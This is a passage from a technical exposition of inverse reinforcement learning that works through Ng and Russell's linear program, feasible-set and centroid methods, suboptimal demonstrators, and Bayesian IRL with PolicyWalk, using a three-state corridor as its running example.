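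Minimums and absolute values aren't linear, but the standard method is to replace them with new variables and linear inequalities. Each state gets a variable that may not exceed any of that state's margins, so maximising it raises it to the smallest margin. Another variable that must be at least $R_i$ and at least $-R_i$ can replace the absolute value. Zhu and colleagues use the first substitution and leave the absolute values to the solver, which gives them $2Nk$ inequalities, or 12 for the corridor.

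With $\lambda = 0$ and entries between −1 and 1, the corridor takes no software at all. There is only one alternative to "right", so the minimums disappear and the three margins simply add up:

| State | Margin |
|---|---|
| s1 | −R1 + 0.1 × R2 + 0.9 × R3 |
| s2 | −R1 − 0.9 × R2 + 1.9 × R3 |
| s3 | −R2 + R3 |
| Sum | −2 × R1 − 1.8 × R2 + 3.8 × R3 |

The sum is largest when R1 and R2 are −1 and R3 is 1. The table (−1, −1, 1) also meets both optimality conditions, so it is the solution. Its margins are 1.8, 3.8 and 2, for a total of 7.6.

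This table is equivalent to the true one, since doubling (0, 0, 1) and subtracting 1 from each entry gives (−1, −1, 1). The match is partly luck, because the program uses only the policy and the dynamics and would return the same answer if the expert's reward were (0.8, 0, 1) or (0, −5, 1). The behaviour doesn't imply that s1 and s2 are equally bad. They get the same value because both entries have negative coefficients in the sum, and with $\lambda = 0$ the program lowers them to the bound.

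Choosing what to maximise is a judgement, and the abstract of the original paper calls these criteria heuristics. Komanduru and Honorio propose a different program that needs neither $\lambda$ nor $R_{\max}$. Among the tables whose margins are all at least 1, it finds one with the smallest sum of absolute values. The margin requirement also excludes the zero table and every other constant table.

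In the corridor, this gives (−0.1, 0, 1), which is close to the true table but has a small penalty in s1. The penalty appears because (0, 0, 1) has a margin of only 0.9 in s1, which is less than required. Raising R3 to about 1.11 would meet the requirement with a total size of 1.11. Lowering R1 to −0.1 meets it with a total size of 1.1, so the program selects that instead. The penalty therefore comes from the required margin and not from anything the expert did.

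A fixed margin is still useful when the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. If the inequalities barely hold, a small error in the estimates can reverse one of them in the real environment. Komanduru and Honorio compared their program with the original on problems with 5 states and 5 actions, and with 7 states and 7 actions. Theirs more often returned a table that made the expert's policy optimal under the true transitions.

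### Results on grids

Ng and Russell tested their program on a 5 × 5 grid. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, Shaz-5's replication of the work, describes an agent that starts in the lower-left square and heads for the upper-right one, where it stays. The agent chooses among the four compass directions, but has a 30% chance of moving at random instead. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) notes that only one square has a reward. The recovered tables became simpler as $\lambda$ grew.

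On this grid, maximising margins can make an arbitrary choice by the expert look like a preference. Four actions and 25 squares give 75 inequalities, though the three for the final square reduce to 0 ≥ 0 because every action there has the same result. On the diagonal between the two corners, moving up and moving right are equally good under the true reward, by symmetry, but a deterministic expert has to choose one. The true table has no margin on these squares, while a table that favours the side the expert chose can have some. Maximising margins therefore pushes the program towards a lopsided table, even though the true one is symmetric.

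Zhu and colleagues returned to the linear program in 2025 and ran it on a 16 × 16 grid with five actions (the four directions and staying put) and a 10% chance of a random action. With $\lambda = 2$ and a bound of 100, it took 1.65 seconds. The recovered table had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one, where 1 means the two tables are proportional and a random table would score about 0. The optimal policies under the two tables agreed in 94% of the states.

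Neither figure is easy to interpret. Adding a constant to a table changes its cosine similarity to other tables but has no effect on behaviour. For example, the corridor's solution (−1, −1, 1) has a similarity of only 0.58 to (0, 0, 1) unless one first puts both tables on the same scale. The constraints guarantee that the expert's policy is optimal under the recovered table, so the policies' disagreement in the remaining 6% of states should come from ties or rounding in the solver rather than a failure to explain the expert.

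The program from 2000 was already convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. Zhu and colleagues make it easy to use by writing it in a form that a general-purpose Python library can solve directly. They also relax the constraints for experts who switch between goals, as in their experiment with the greedy snake. They argue that convexity matters in neuroscience and psychology because later experiments may depend on the recovered reward, and most other IRL methods search for a local optimum and may find a different one on each run. This is an advantage, but a convex program can still have several equally good solutions, and which one is returned then depends on the solver.

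### Keeping the whole feasible set

Some methods estimate the entire feasible set and postpone choosing a table. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, in *Offline Inverse RL*, trace this line of work to Metelli and colleagues in 2021. The approach is attractive because some predictions don't depend on which table is chosen. If someone swaps the corridor's two actions, heading for s3 is still optimal under every feasible table. If the discount factor drops to 0.5, the best action in s1 depends on the table, so an observer can't tell what the expert will do there.

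An extra observation can shrink the set of tables only slightly. Suppose the demonstrations start in s2, so nobody sees the expert's choice in s1. The moves right in s2 and s3 require only that no state has a higher reward than s3. This allows tables such as (0.95, 0, 1), under which the expert would stay in s1 if it started there. A third of the tables with entries between −1 and 1 meet this requirement. Seeing the expert move right in s1 as well rules out only one in twenty of those.

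To act in a new environment, though, a learner has to settle on a policy. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the existing approaches into three groups:

- "Best-case" methods take some reward from the feasible set and plan as if it were the true one. Ng and Russell's program works this way if one plans with its answer.
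- "Worst-case" methods look for the policy whose largest possible loss, over all feasible rewards, is smallest. They can be too cautious and hard to compute, and they need a bound on the rewards, since otherwise the worst loss is infinite.
- "On-average" methods minimise the expected loss, with weights on the feasible rewards.

The last of these can be simplified. For a given policy, value is linear in the reward, so the policy with the smallest average loss is the one that is optimal for the average reward. In the corridor, if all feasible tables with entries between −1 and 1 have equal weight, their average is about (−0.29, −0.24, 0.50). This has the same general shape as the linear program's answer but is less extreme.

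Lazzati and Metelli prove that equal weights can favour some policies over others. In the corridor, if one draws each table entry uniformly between −1 and 1, "always right" is optimal for 19 tables in 60. The policy that differs only by moving left in s1 is optimal for 1 in 60, because R1 must fall in the narrow gap between 0.1 × R2 + 0.9 × R3 and R3. Before seeing any behaviour, an observer with these weights would therefore consider the first policy nineteen times as likely as the second.

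To fix this, Lazzati and Metelli spread the weight evenly over a different set of rewards, defined by bounds on the optimal values and advantages instead of on the rewards themselves. Every deterministic policy then has the same total weight. Their rewards depend on the action as well as the state. They call the average of the feasible rewards the centroid. After rescaling, it is 1 for the action the expert takes in each state it visits and 0 for the other actions there.

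One can build any state-action reward from a value for each state and an advantage for each action. The values are as likely to be positive as negative, so they average to zero. The expert's action always has an advantage of zero, while the advantages of the other actions are spread evenly between some negative bound and zero, so they average to half that bound. The average reward therefore depends only on whether the action is the expert's.

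So averaging over everything the expert might want produces a reward for copying the expert. Lazzati and Metelli's simulations confirm this. Their expert moves right for a few steps on a 10 × 10 grid and then stops. When they planned with the centroid on a grid where the arrow actions have the opposite effects, the agent tried to replay the expert's actions. In the corridor with swapped actions, planning with the centroid would likewise choose "right" everywhere and send the agent to s1, whereas every feasible state table would send it to s3. The state tables do better here because they assume that the expert doesn't simply like pressing "right", and averaging can't supply that assumption.

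Still, the centroid does more than copy the expert. It can also guide an agent in states that the expert never visited, which behaviour cloning can't do. In those states, the algorithm gives each action a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions. If the demonstrations in the corridor start in s2, both actions in s1 have a reward of 0.5. An agent that starts in s1 does best by moving to s2, where it can get a reward of 1 at every step by imitating the expert.

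### Experts who make mistakes

All of this assumes that the expert is optimal, so a single mistake can rule out the true reward table. Suppose the true table is (0, 0, 1), but the expert wrongly pushes against the wall in s1. If this behaviour were optimal, R1 would have to be at least 0.1 × R2 + 0.9 × R3, but in the true table R1 is 0 and that sum is 0.9.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) replace the requirement of optimality with a tolerance. Each demonstrator has an upper limit on how much reward it loses compared with the best policy, and a reward table is feasible if the loss stays within that limit. The constraints are still linear. To fix the scale, they require rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, and they multiply values by $1-\gamma$. For the mistaken demonstrator in the corridor, the loss is 8.1 when it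 starts in s1 and 0 otherwise. If all three starting states are equally likely, the average loss is 2.7, which becomes 0.27 on this scale. The true table is therefore feasible again if the tolerance is at least 0.27.

Allowing a tolerance also admits many other tables, so more demonstrators are needed to narrow the set. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can never grow. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards come close to those that fit an ideal expert if some mixture of the demonstrators is nearly optimal. They can also come close when no demonstrator performs well overall, as long as the demonstrators' constraints together rule out the wrong rewards.

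They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden portals that offer shortcuts. In the harder of two experiments, each demonstrator knew about one portal and ignored the rest. The researchers measured how far truly optimal behaviour would fall short of the best possible under the recovered reward, where 0 is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL, a standard method that looks for one reward that makes all the demonstrations likely, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. This method treats what the demonstrators do often as what they want, so when each of them ignores 19 portals, the reward it recovers mostly favours ignoring portals.

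Constant rewards also satisfy these constraints, so Kim and colleagues need a rule for choosing. They pick the feasible reward with the largest gap between the average return of the demonstrators and that of a baseline known to be worse, such as an agent that moves at random. This rule is closely related to Ng and Russell's 2000 program, because the gap between an optimal expert and a baseline equals the sum of the margins between the expert's actions and the baseline's, weighted by how often the baseline visits each state. In the corridor, with equally likely starting states, a random agent spends a third of its time in each state. The gap is then proportional to −2 × R1 − 1.8 × R2 + 3.8 × R3, the sum that the 2000 program maximises, and on Kim and colleagues' scale the best table is (0, 0, 1). In larger problems the two rules can differ, because a baseline rarely visits all states equally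 often and doesn't always make the second-best choice.

The right tolerances may be unknown in practice. If the observer in the corridor sets the tolerance at 0.2, the true table is excluded again. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose tolerances and tightening them gradually, while checking how well the recovered reward performs and whether the constraints can still be met.

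## A probability distribution over tables: Ramachandran and Amir

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir proposed Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, in which the observer starts with a probability distribution over reward tables, watches the expert, and updates the distribution with Bayes' theorem. The linear program returns only one table, but this distribution can include many. It can also give them different probabilities, whereas the feasible set treats all its members alike.

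Ramachandran and Amir motivate the distribution with a four-state problem in which the expert keeps returning to one state. The expert's action in that state leads back to it with probability 0.4 and to each of two other states with probability 0.3. A high reward in any of these three states would explain the behaviour. A distribution over reward tables can assign a probability to each explanation.

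### Prior, expert and posterior

The prior $P(R)$ describes what the observer believes about the table before seeing any behaviour. To learn from behaviour, the observer also needs a model of how the expert chooses. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert tries to maximise total reward, so it doesn't take random actions just to explore, and that its policy stays the same over time. Each choice then depends only on the table and the current state, and the probability of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of its choices.

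Their expert is a softmax expert. In the form that is now usual, the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\Pr(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha Q^*(s,b,R)}},$$

where $Q^*(s,a,R)$ is the optimal Q-value under table $R$. The number $\alpha$ expresses the observer's confidence in the expert. At $\alpha = 0$ the expert chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows the best action becomes almost certain. Under the corridor table (0, 0, 1), $\alpha = 1$ gives a move to the right a probability of 0.69 in s1, 0.85 in s2 and 0.71 in s3. With $\alpha = 10$, all three are above 0.999.

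The expert in the 2007 paper makes mistakes but rates every action as if it would make none later. It differs a little from the expert in the results on recovering a table up to a constant, whose values include a bonus for keeping choices random.

Bayes' theorem combines the two parts. For a record $O$ of pairs $(s_i, a_i)$, the posterior is

$$\Pr(R \mid O) \;\propto\; P(R)\,\prod_i \Pr(a_i \mid s_i, R),$$

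up to a constant that is the same for every table. The record may be a few scattered choices, it may contain contradictions, and it may come from several experts who share a reward.

Doubling every reward has the same effect on the choices as doubling $\alpha$, so a value of $\alpha$ means little until the observer also fixes the scale of the rewards. Brown and Niekum (2017) fix the scale in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by requiring the absolute values of the unknown reward weights to sum to 1.

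### The missing sum over actions

Ramachandran and Amir write the probability of a choice as $e^{\alpha Q^*}/Z_i$, and then fold all the $Z_i$ into one constant. Their printed posterior is therefore proportional to

$$P(R)\,e^{\alpha \sum_i Q^*(s_i,a_i,R)}.$$

But for the choice probabilities in a state to add up to 1, $Z_i$ has to be the sum over actions in the softmax formula. That sum depends on $R$, so it can't be part of a constant.

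A constant table shows how much this matters. Suppose the observer sees the expert move right once in s2 and once in s3, and sets $\alpha = 1$:

| Table | Printed weight | Softmax probability of the two moves |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | $e^{19}$ | 0.60 |
| (1, 1, 1) | $e^{20}$ | 0.25 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0, 0) | $e^{14.58}$ | 0.05 |

Under (1, 1, 1) the expert has no reason to prefer either direction, yet the printed formula gives this table 2.7 times the weight of the true one. It also gives (1, 0, 0), under which both moves are mistakes, about two million times the weight of the table of zeros. Raising an entry in a table never lowers any $Q^*$, so with a uniform prior the printed formula gives the greatest weight to the table with every entry at its upper limit, whatever the expert did.

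Later authors mostly corrected this without comment. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include the sum over actions and attribute the formula to the 2007 paper, as do Brown and Niekum, and Bajgar and colleagues. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, read the likelihood as proportional to $e^{\alpha Q^*}$. They describe the result as a Gibbs posterior, which updates beliefs with an exponentiated score in place of a true likelihood, and they warn that evidence can then move beliefs in the wrong direction. The constant table seems to confirm their warning for the printed formula. With the sum restored, though, the softmax is an ordinary probability distribution over actions, and Bayes' theorem applies without further conditions.

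### Which prior?

If the observer knows nothing that links one state to another, Ramachandran and Amir suggest drawing all the entries independently from the same distribution. They offer several:

| Prior | Density of an entry $r$, up to a constant | Belief about the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 for $r$ between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ | only their range is known |
| Gaussian | $e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$ | most are negligible and large ones are very rare |
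| Laplace | $e^{-\lvert r\rvert/2\sigma}$ | most are negligible but a few may be large |
| Beta | $\left[\frac{r}{R_{\max}}\left(1-\frac{r}{R_{\max}}\right)\right]^{-1/2}$ | each is near the bottom or the top of the range |

Ramachandran and Amir suggest that an observer who doesn't want to name a range could use the "improper" prior $P(R) = 1$ for every table. It is improper because its total probability is infinite. This can be harmless if the data make the posterior's total finite, but here they can't, because adding a constant to every entry leaves the expert's choice probabilities unchanged. The posterior therefore has the same value along an infinite line of tables, and its total is infinite too.

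The Gaussian and Laplace priors both favour small rewards, but only the Gaussian favours spreading the same total reward across states. With $\sigma = 1$, it makes a reward of 1 in each of two states about 2.7 times as probable as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other, while the Laplace prior makes them equally probable. This comparison does not establish whether the choice of prior explains the many zeros in recovered tables.

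Ramachandran and Amir intend the Beta prior for planning tasks, in which most states have low or negative rewards and a few goal states have high ones. The density they print doesn't quite fit this description, because it is symmetric. It puts half of all states in the upper half of the range and about a fifth of them above 90% of the maximum, which would mean about 20 goals in a maze of 100 squares. It also excludes negative rewards, because it runs from 0 to $R_{\max}$. A lopsided Beta distribution fits better. For example, if the two exponents are −0.95 and −0.05 instead of −1/2 and −1/2, the average reward is 5% of the maximum.

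Independent entries make no sense when the observer knows that some states resemble each other. In a dungeon game, picking up the treasure is worth about the same whether or not some door is locked. For such cases the paper borrows the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets:

$$P(R) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-J\sum_{(s,s')} R(s)R(s') \;-\; H\sum_s R(s)\Big).$$

The first sum is over pairs of neighbouring states, which here are states that differ in a single yes-or-no fact. $J$ controls how strongly neighbours influence each other, and $H$ shifts all rewards up or down. Because of the minus sign, $J$ has to be negative for the prior to favour similar rewards in neighbouring states. If adjacent corridor states count as neighbours, then with $J = -1$ and $H = 0$ the table (1, 1, 1) has a weight of 7.4, (0, 0, 1) a weight of 1 and (1, −1, 1) a weight of 0.14. The products grow with the size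 of the rewards, so this prior also needs a limit on the range of the rewards.

### The corridor posterior

Suppose the prior is uniform between −1 and 1, the expert is faultless ($\alpha$ tends to infinity), and the demonstrations start in s2. The observer sees moves to the right in s2 and s3 and nothing in s1. These moves imply only that R1 ≤ R3 and R2 ≤ R3, as the feasible-set calculation showed, so the posterior is uniform over the tables that satisfy both conditions.

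Its mean takes only a few lines to find:

1. The prior draws three independent numbers between −1 and 1, and the data say that the third is the largest.
2. The largest of three such numbers lies, on average, three quarters of the way up the range, at 0.5.
3. Given R3, each of the other two is uniform between −1 and R3, so its average is (R3 − 1)/2.
4. Averaging over R3 gives (0.5 − 1)/2 = −0.25.

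The posterior mean is therefore (−0.25, −0.25, 0.5), and "always right" is the optimal policy under it. If the observer also sees the expert move right in s1, the mean barely changes.

The mean minimises the expected squared distance to the true table, while the median of each entry minimises the expected sum of absolute errors. Here the medians are about (−0.31, −0.31, 0.59). The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the most probable table, is not unique here because every feasible table is equally probable.

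States s1 and s2 have the same posterior, although the expert passed through s2 and never entered s1. The data set only an upper limit on R1, because an expert who could do better in s1 would have gone there. A reward of −1,000 in s1 would produce exactly the same moves as a reward of 0, since the expert would head right from s2 in either case. The lower limit on R1 comes only from the prior. If the prior allowed rewards from −10 to 1, the posterior mean would be about (−5.9, −5.9, −1.75), but the behaviour and the ordering of the states would not change.

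The upper limit also depends on whether the expert can reach the state. If the corridor had a fourth state behind a locked door, the posterior for its reward would equal the prior.

The observer can also see from a distribution how uncertain the rewards remain after the demonstrations. The mean reward of s1 is negative, but there is still a 31% chance that its true reward is positive.

### Sampling with PolicyWalk

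The corridor is small enough for pen and paper. If each entry could take 21 values, there would be 9,261 tables to check, but with $N$ states there would be $21^N$. Ramachandran and Amir therefore estimate the mean from samples. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, wanders at random from table to table in such a way that, in the long run, it visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. It works like this:

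1. Pick a random table $R$ on a grid with spacing $\delta$.
2. Find an optimal policy $\pi$ for $R$ by policy iteration.
3. Pick a neighbouring table $\tilde R$ at random. Neighbours differ by $\delta$ in one entry.
4. Compute the Q-values of the old policy $\pi$ under the new table $\tilde R$. For a fixed policy these are linear in the rewards, so this needs no search.
5. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the one $\pi$ picks, continue policy iteration from $\pi$ until it finds an optimal policy for $\tilde R$. Otherwise $\pi$ is still optimal.
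6. Divide the posterior probability of $\tilde R$ by that of $R$. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to $\tilde R$. If it is less than 1, move with that probability and otherwise stay at $R$.
7. Repeat from step 3, and eventually return the current table.

Each returned table is one sample, and the estimate of the mean is the average of many.

For an example step in the corridor, let $\delta$ be 0.1 and $\alpha$ be 1, and suppose the demonstrations contain one move right in s2 and one in s3. The walk is at (0.9, 0, 1), and the proposed next table is (1, 0, 1). Under the proposed table, staying in s1 is better than heading for s3, so policy iteration switches the action in s1 to left. Moving left in s2 is now as good as moving right, so the probability of the observed move there falls from 0.71 to 0.5. The probability of the observed move in s3 stays the same. The ratio is therefore 0.5/0.71,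 and the walk moves with a probability of about 0.70. With the printed formula, which leaves out the sum over actions, the ratio would be 1 and the walk would always move, because the Q-values of the two observed actions are the same under both tables.

Steps 3 and 6, without the policy, are the standard Metropolis walk on a grid, which Frieze and Kannan (1999) describe and analyse in *Log-Sobolev Inequalities and Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions*. The acceptance rule makes moves between any two neighbouring tables equally frequent in both directions in the long run. If one table has posterior probability $p$ and the other has a larger probability $q$, the walk always accepts a proposed move up, and accepts a move down with probability $p/q$. Moves up then happen at a rate proportional to $p$, and moves down at a rate proportional to $q \times p/q = p$, so the walk keeps visiting the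 two tables in the proportions $p$ and $q$. The rule uses only ratios, so the walk doesn't need the posterior's normalising constant.

PolicyWalk's own contribution is to keep the optimal policy for one table as the starting point for the next. Neighbouring tables usually have the same or nearly the same optimal policy, so policy iteration needs few or no updates. Still, Brown and Niekum name repeatedly solving the decision process as one of the main drawbacks of their own method, which uses a variant of PolicyWalk. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses PolicyWalk for a structured environment, but switches to a faster successor, ValueWalk, for one in which every state has its own random reward.

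### How fast does the walk converge?

A random walk of this kind is useful only if its starting point stops affecting its samples in a reasonable time. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, under a uniform prior with $R_{\max}$ of order $1/N$, PolicyWalk needs only on the order of $N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps to get within an error $\varepsilon$ of the posterior.

The proof rests on a result by Applegate and Kannan about functions whose logarithm is concave, so that they have a single peak. As *Sampling and Integration of Logconcave Functions* (2024) summarises it, their method uses a grid fine enough for the function to change little within each cell. In the version that Ramachandran and Amir use, the logarithm $f$ may depart from concavity by some slack $\beta$, and the number of steps is of order

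$$n^2 d^2 L^2 e^{2\beta}\log(1/\varepsilon),$$

where $n$ is the number of entries, each between $-d$ and $d$, and $L$ limits how steeply $f$ can change.

The slack is necessary because the printed posterior has the wrong shape for this result. $Q^*$ is the largest of many linear functions of the table, one for each policy, so it is convex, and so is the logarithm of the printed posterior under a uniform prior. Ramachandran and Amir get around this by bounding how much $f$ can vary at all. With about $N$ observations, $f$ stays between $-\alpha N R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and the same number with a plus sign, so the slack is at most

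$$\beta = \frac{2\alpha N R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $R_{\max}$ is of order $1/N$, the $N$ cancels and $\beta$ no longer depends on the number of states. A similar argument works if we restore the sum over actions, but with a larger constant.

Ramachandran and Amir say that small rewards are "not really a restriction", because multiplying them by a constant doesn't change the optimal policy. It does change the posterior, because at a fixed $\alpha$ smaller rewards make the expert look more erratic. Suppose there are 1,000 states, two actions, $\alpha = 1$, a discount of 0.9 and rewards of at most 0.001 in size. All values then lie between −0.01 and 0.01, and the expert chooses the better action with a probability below 50.5%, even where the choice is clearest. A thousand observations of this expert provide no more evidence in total than ten observations do in a problem with ten states, but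 they have to determine a hundred times as many reward entries.

To keep the expert as reliable as before, $\alpha$ has to grow in proportion to $N$. Then $\beta$ does too, and the bound on the number of steps becomes exponential in $N$. The proof relies on $f$ being nearly flat and uses almost nothing else about the decision process or the demonstrations, so it shows fast mixing mainly where there is little to learn. Even there, the constant can be very large. With $\alpha = 1$, a discount of 0.9 and $R_{\max} = 1/N$, $\beta$ is 20 and $e^{2\beta}$ is about $2 \times 10^{17}$.

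The theorem gives an upper bound, and the walk may well do much better in practice. But experiments would have to show how much better, and Bajgar and colleagues say this kind of sampling scales poorly to higher dimensions.

### From a distribution to a policy

Suppose the observer wants to act well and doesn't need the reward itself. For a given true table, a policy's loss in a state is the optimal value there minus the policy's value. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the posterior mean table has the smallest expected loss. Lazzati and Metelli's "on-average" approach is based on this result. Values are linear in the table, so a policy's expected value over the posterior is its value under the mean table, and the optimal policy for that table maximises it in every state at once. The optimal value under the true table doesn't depend on which policy the observer picks,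 so the same policy also has the smallest expected loss in every state. The observer can therefore plan once with the mean table instead of searching over policies and tables.

The theorem in the paper goes further and covers every norm $p$, meaning every standard way to combine the losses in different states into one number. The argument works for the 1-norm, which adds them up, but it fails for others. Suppose an agent may start in either of two rooms, each with two doors, and a coin toss has decided what lies behind them:

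| | Room X, door 1 | Room X, door 2 | Room Y, door 1 | Room Y, door 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Tails | 11 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Door 1 has the higher mean in both rooms, 5.5 against 5. Taking door 1 in both rooms loses 10 in room X on heads and 10 in room Y on tails, so the larger loss is always 10. Taking door 1 in X and door 2 in Y loses 10 and 11 on heads but nothing on tails, so the larger loss is 11 on heads and 0 on tails, an average of 5.5. An observer who cares about the worst starting state should choose the second policy, even though the first has a smaller total loss on average.

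Choi and Kim object to using the mean at all. In their example, five states form a chain. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other jumps back to the first state. The true reward table is (0.1, 0, 0, 0, 1), and the expert always tries to go right. The observer sees the expert's choice in every state, knows the three middle rewards and has a prior centred on the true values of the other two. Still, the optimal policy for the posterior mean uses the jump action in the first state. Under a uniform prior, it uses that action in the second state as well. The MAP table gives the right policy in both cases.

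Choi and Kim explain that the mean averages over the entire reward space, including infinitely many rewards that contradict the behaviour. Those rewards affect the mean only because $\alpha$ is finite. If the observer trusted the expert completely, the mean would agree with the demonstrated policy, because any average of feasible tables is itself feasible. With a finite $\alpha$, the observer considers it possible that the expert made a mistake. The mean is the best basis for action if that belief is right, but in the example it is wrong.

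Choi and Kim's experiments used 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 grids, divided into square regions with one unknown reward each. They report results from Bayesian sampling with a uniform prior in four settings. The posterior mean was closer to the true rewards than the MAP estimate in all four, but the MAP estimate gave the better policy in three. With the prior that had generated the rewards, the MAP estimate gave the better policy in all four. If the model of the expert had been correct and the walk had converged, the mean should have given the better policy on average, so probably at least one of these conditions failed. They list no sampling results for their largest problems, with 576 and 1,024 unknown rewards.

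### Is the linear program a special case?

Ramachandran and Amir also state that, when the expert is optimal and its whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP table under a Laplace prior. They print no proof. The logarithm of this posterior is, up to a constant,

$$\sum_s \log \Pr(a_1 \mid s, R) \;-\; \frac{1}{2\sigma}\sum_i |R_i|.$$

The second part matches the penalty in the linear program, but the first part doesn't match the program's sum of margins. With two actions and a table that makes the expert optimal, each state contributes $-\log(1+e^{-\alpha\gamma m})$ to the first part, where $m$ is the margin in that state. The linear program adds up the margins themselves, so raising a margin by 1 adds 1 to its total whether the margin starts at 0 or at 10. With $\alpha = 1$ and a discount of 0.9, raising a margin from 0 to 1 adds 0.35 to the log posterior, but raising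 it from 10 to 11 adds less than 0.0001, because the expert's action already has a probability close to 1.

The theorem is about an optimal expert, which corresponds to a very large $\alpha$. In the corridor, the MAP table shrinks towards zero as $\alpha$ grows, because tiny rewards are then enough to explain faultless behaviour and the prior gives small rewards higher probability. Its proportions approach those of (−0.1, 0, 1), the table that Komanduru and Honorio's program returns. Ng and Russell's program returns (−1, −1, 1) without a penalty, (0, 0, 1) when $\lambda$ is between 2 and 3.8, and all zeros when $\lambda$ is higher.

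Using the printed posterior, without the sum over actions, makes the match with the linear program worse. The first part of this posterior adds up the expert's values, which in the corridor gives R1 + 1.9 × R2 + 27.1 × R3 for tables that make "always right" optimal. The linear program maximises −2 × R1 − 1.8 × R2 + 3.8 × R3 before the penalty. High rewards in s1 and s2 therefore count in a table's favour in the first expression but against it in the second.

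The objectives come close only when there are two actions and the rewards are bounded so tightly that $\alpha\gamma m$ is always small. The logarithm is then nearly a straight line, so the first part of the log posterior is nearly proportional to the sum of margins. But the expert is then choosing almost at random, which is the opposite of what the theorem assumes. With more than two actions, the objectives differ even when $\alpha\gamma m$ is small, because the softmax compares the expert's action with the average action, while the linear program compares it with the next-best one.

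Choi and Kim later showed that the version of Ng and Russell's method that works from recorded trajectories is also equivalent to MAP estimation, with a uniform prior and a likelihood based on the gap between the expert's value and the best possible value. A suitable choice of likelihood can turn many algorithms into MAP estimates, so we learn little about the softmax expert in particular from such an equivalence.

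### Experiments

Ramachandran and Amir generated random decision processes with between 10 and 1,000 states and drew the rewards from Gaussian distributions. They simulated two kinds of imperfect expert. One used Q-learning, with the learning rate adjusted so that it came reasonably close to the optimal policy without reaching it. The other maximised the total reward over the next $k$ steps, with $k$ slightly below the length of the task. The second is a harder test of the model, which assumes a softmax expert that makes mistakes at random, because a short-sighted agent makes the same mistakes every time.

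Ramachandran and Amir ran PolicyWalk with a uniform prior, although the true rewards were Gaussian, and compared it with Ng and Russell's method. They report that, for both experts, PolicyWalk recovered tables substantially closer to the true ones, and the resulting policies had substantially lower loss.

The distance between a recovered table and the true one is weak evidence of how well a method works. Ramachandran (2011), in *Knowledge and Ignorance in Reinforcement Learning*, says the Bayesian approach is distinguished by its emphasis on an accurate reward. But a posterior mean has an advantage on this measure because its values are less extreme. In the corridor with demonstrations from s2, the posterior mean lies 0.61 from the true table (0, 0, 1). The linear program uses the whole policy, yet its table (−1, −1, 1) lies 1.41 away, although both tables lead to "always right". A table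 of zeros is closer than the linear program's, at a distance of 1, even though it explains none of the demonstrated behavior.

Policy loss is a better measure, and the improvement there is more convincing, but it isn't clear how much of that improvement comes from having a distribution. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes optimal behaviour, and neither simulated expert was optimal, so part of the gain may come from allowing for mistakes. Ramachandran and Amir report no value for $\alpha$, no trajectory length and no number of runs. Both plotted losses combine errors over all states, so they tend to rise with $N$ even if the error in each state stays the same. The curves can therefore be used to compare methods at a given size, but they don't show how quickly either method gets worse as problems grow.

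For a 16-state problem, they also compared the posterior with the rewards that had actually led the expert to produce the same trajectory. In scatter plots of the rewards of two states, the two sets of points looked very similar. This is a useful check on the sampler, though it covers only two of the 16 entries. The printed formula, which lacks the sum over actions, would tend to push samples towards the maximum reward, so the good match suggests that the program included the sum or that $\alpha$ was small.

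In the last experiment, the researchers filled the dungeons of the adventure games with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge. They recovered the rewards significantly better with the Ising prior than with the uniform or Gaussian prior, presumably because a reward learned in one state also informs the estimates for neighbouring states. They measured only the distance between tables, so the experiment doesn't show whether the Ising prior also led to better play.

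Brown and Niekum tested how much the choice of $\alpha$ matters, using 200 random 9 × 9 grids. Each square had one of eight terrain types, so there were eight unknown rewards instead of 81. From samples of the posterior, they calculated an upper bound on how much worse a policy might do than the best one. The demonstrator took an optimal action 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. With $\alpha = 50$, the bounds were often too low because the method treated the random moves as deliberate. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave reliable bounds. Earlier work had used values between 25 and 500 for good experts.

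With faultless demonstrations and $\alpha = 100$, a single demonstration gave a bound that held in 98% of trials and exceeded the true loss by 0.94 on average. An earlier bound, which doesn't use a posterior, exceeded the true loss by about 143 after one demonstration and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to do as well.

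## Grouping states with shared features: Abbeel and Ng

Brown and Niekum's grids had 81 squares but only eight unknown rewards, because squares with the same terrain shared one. Abbeel and Ng had reduced the number of unknowns in the same way in 2004. Their MDPs were finite, but they wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, so the only unknowns were the $k$ weights, one per feature, rather than a table with one value per state.

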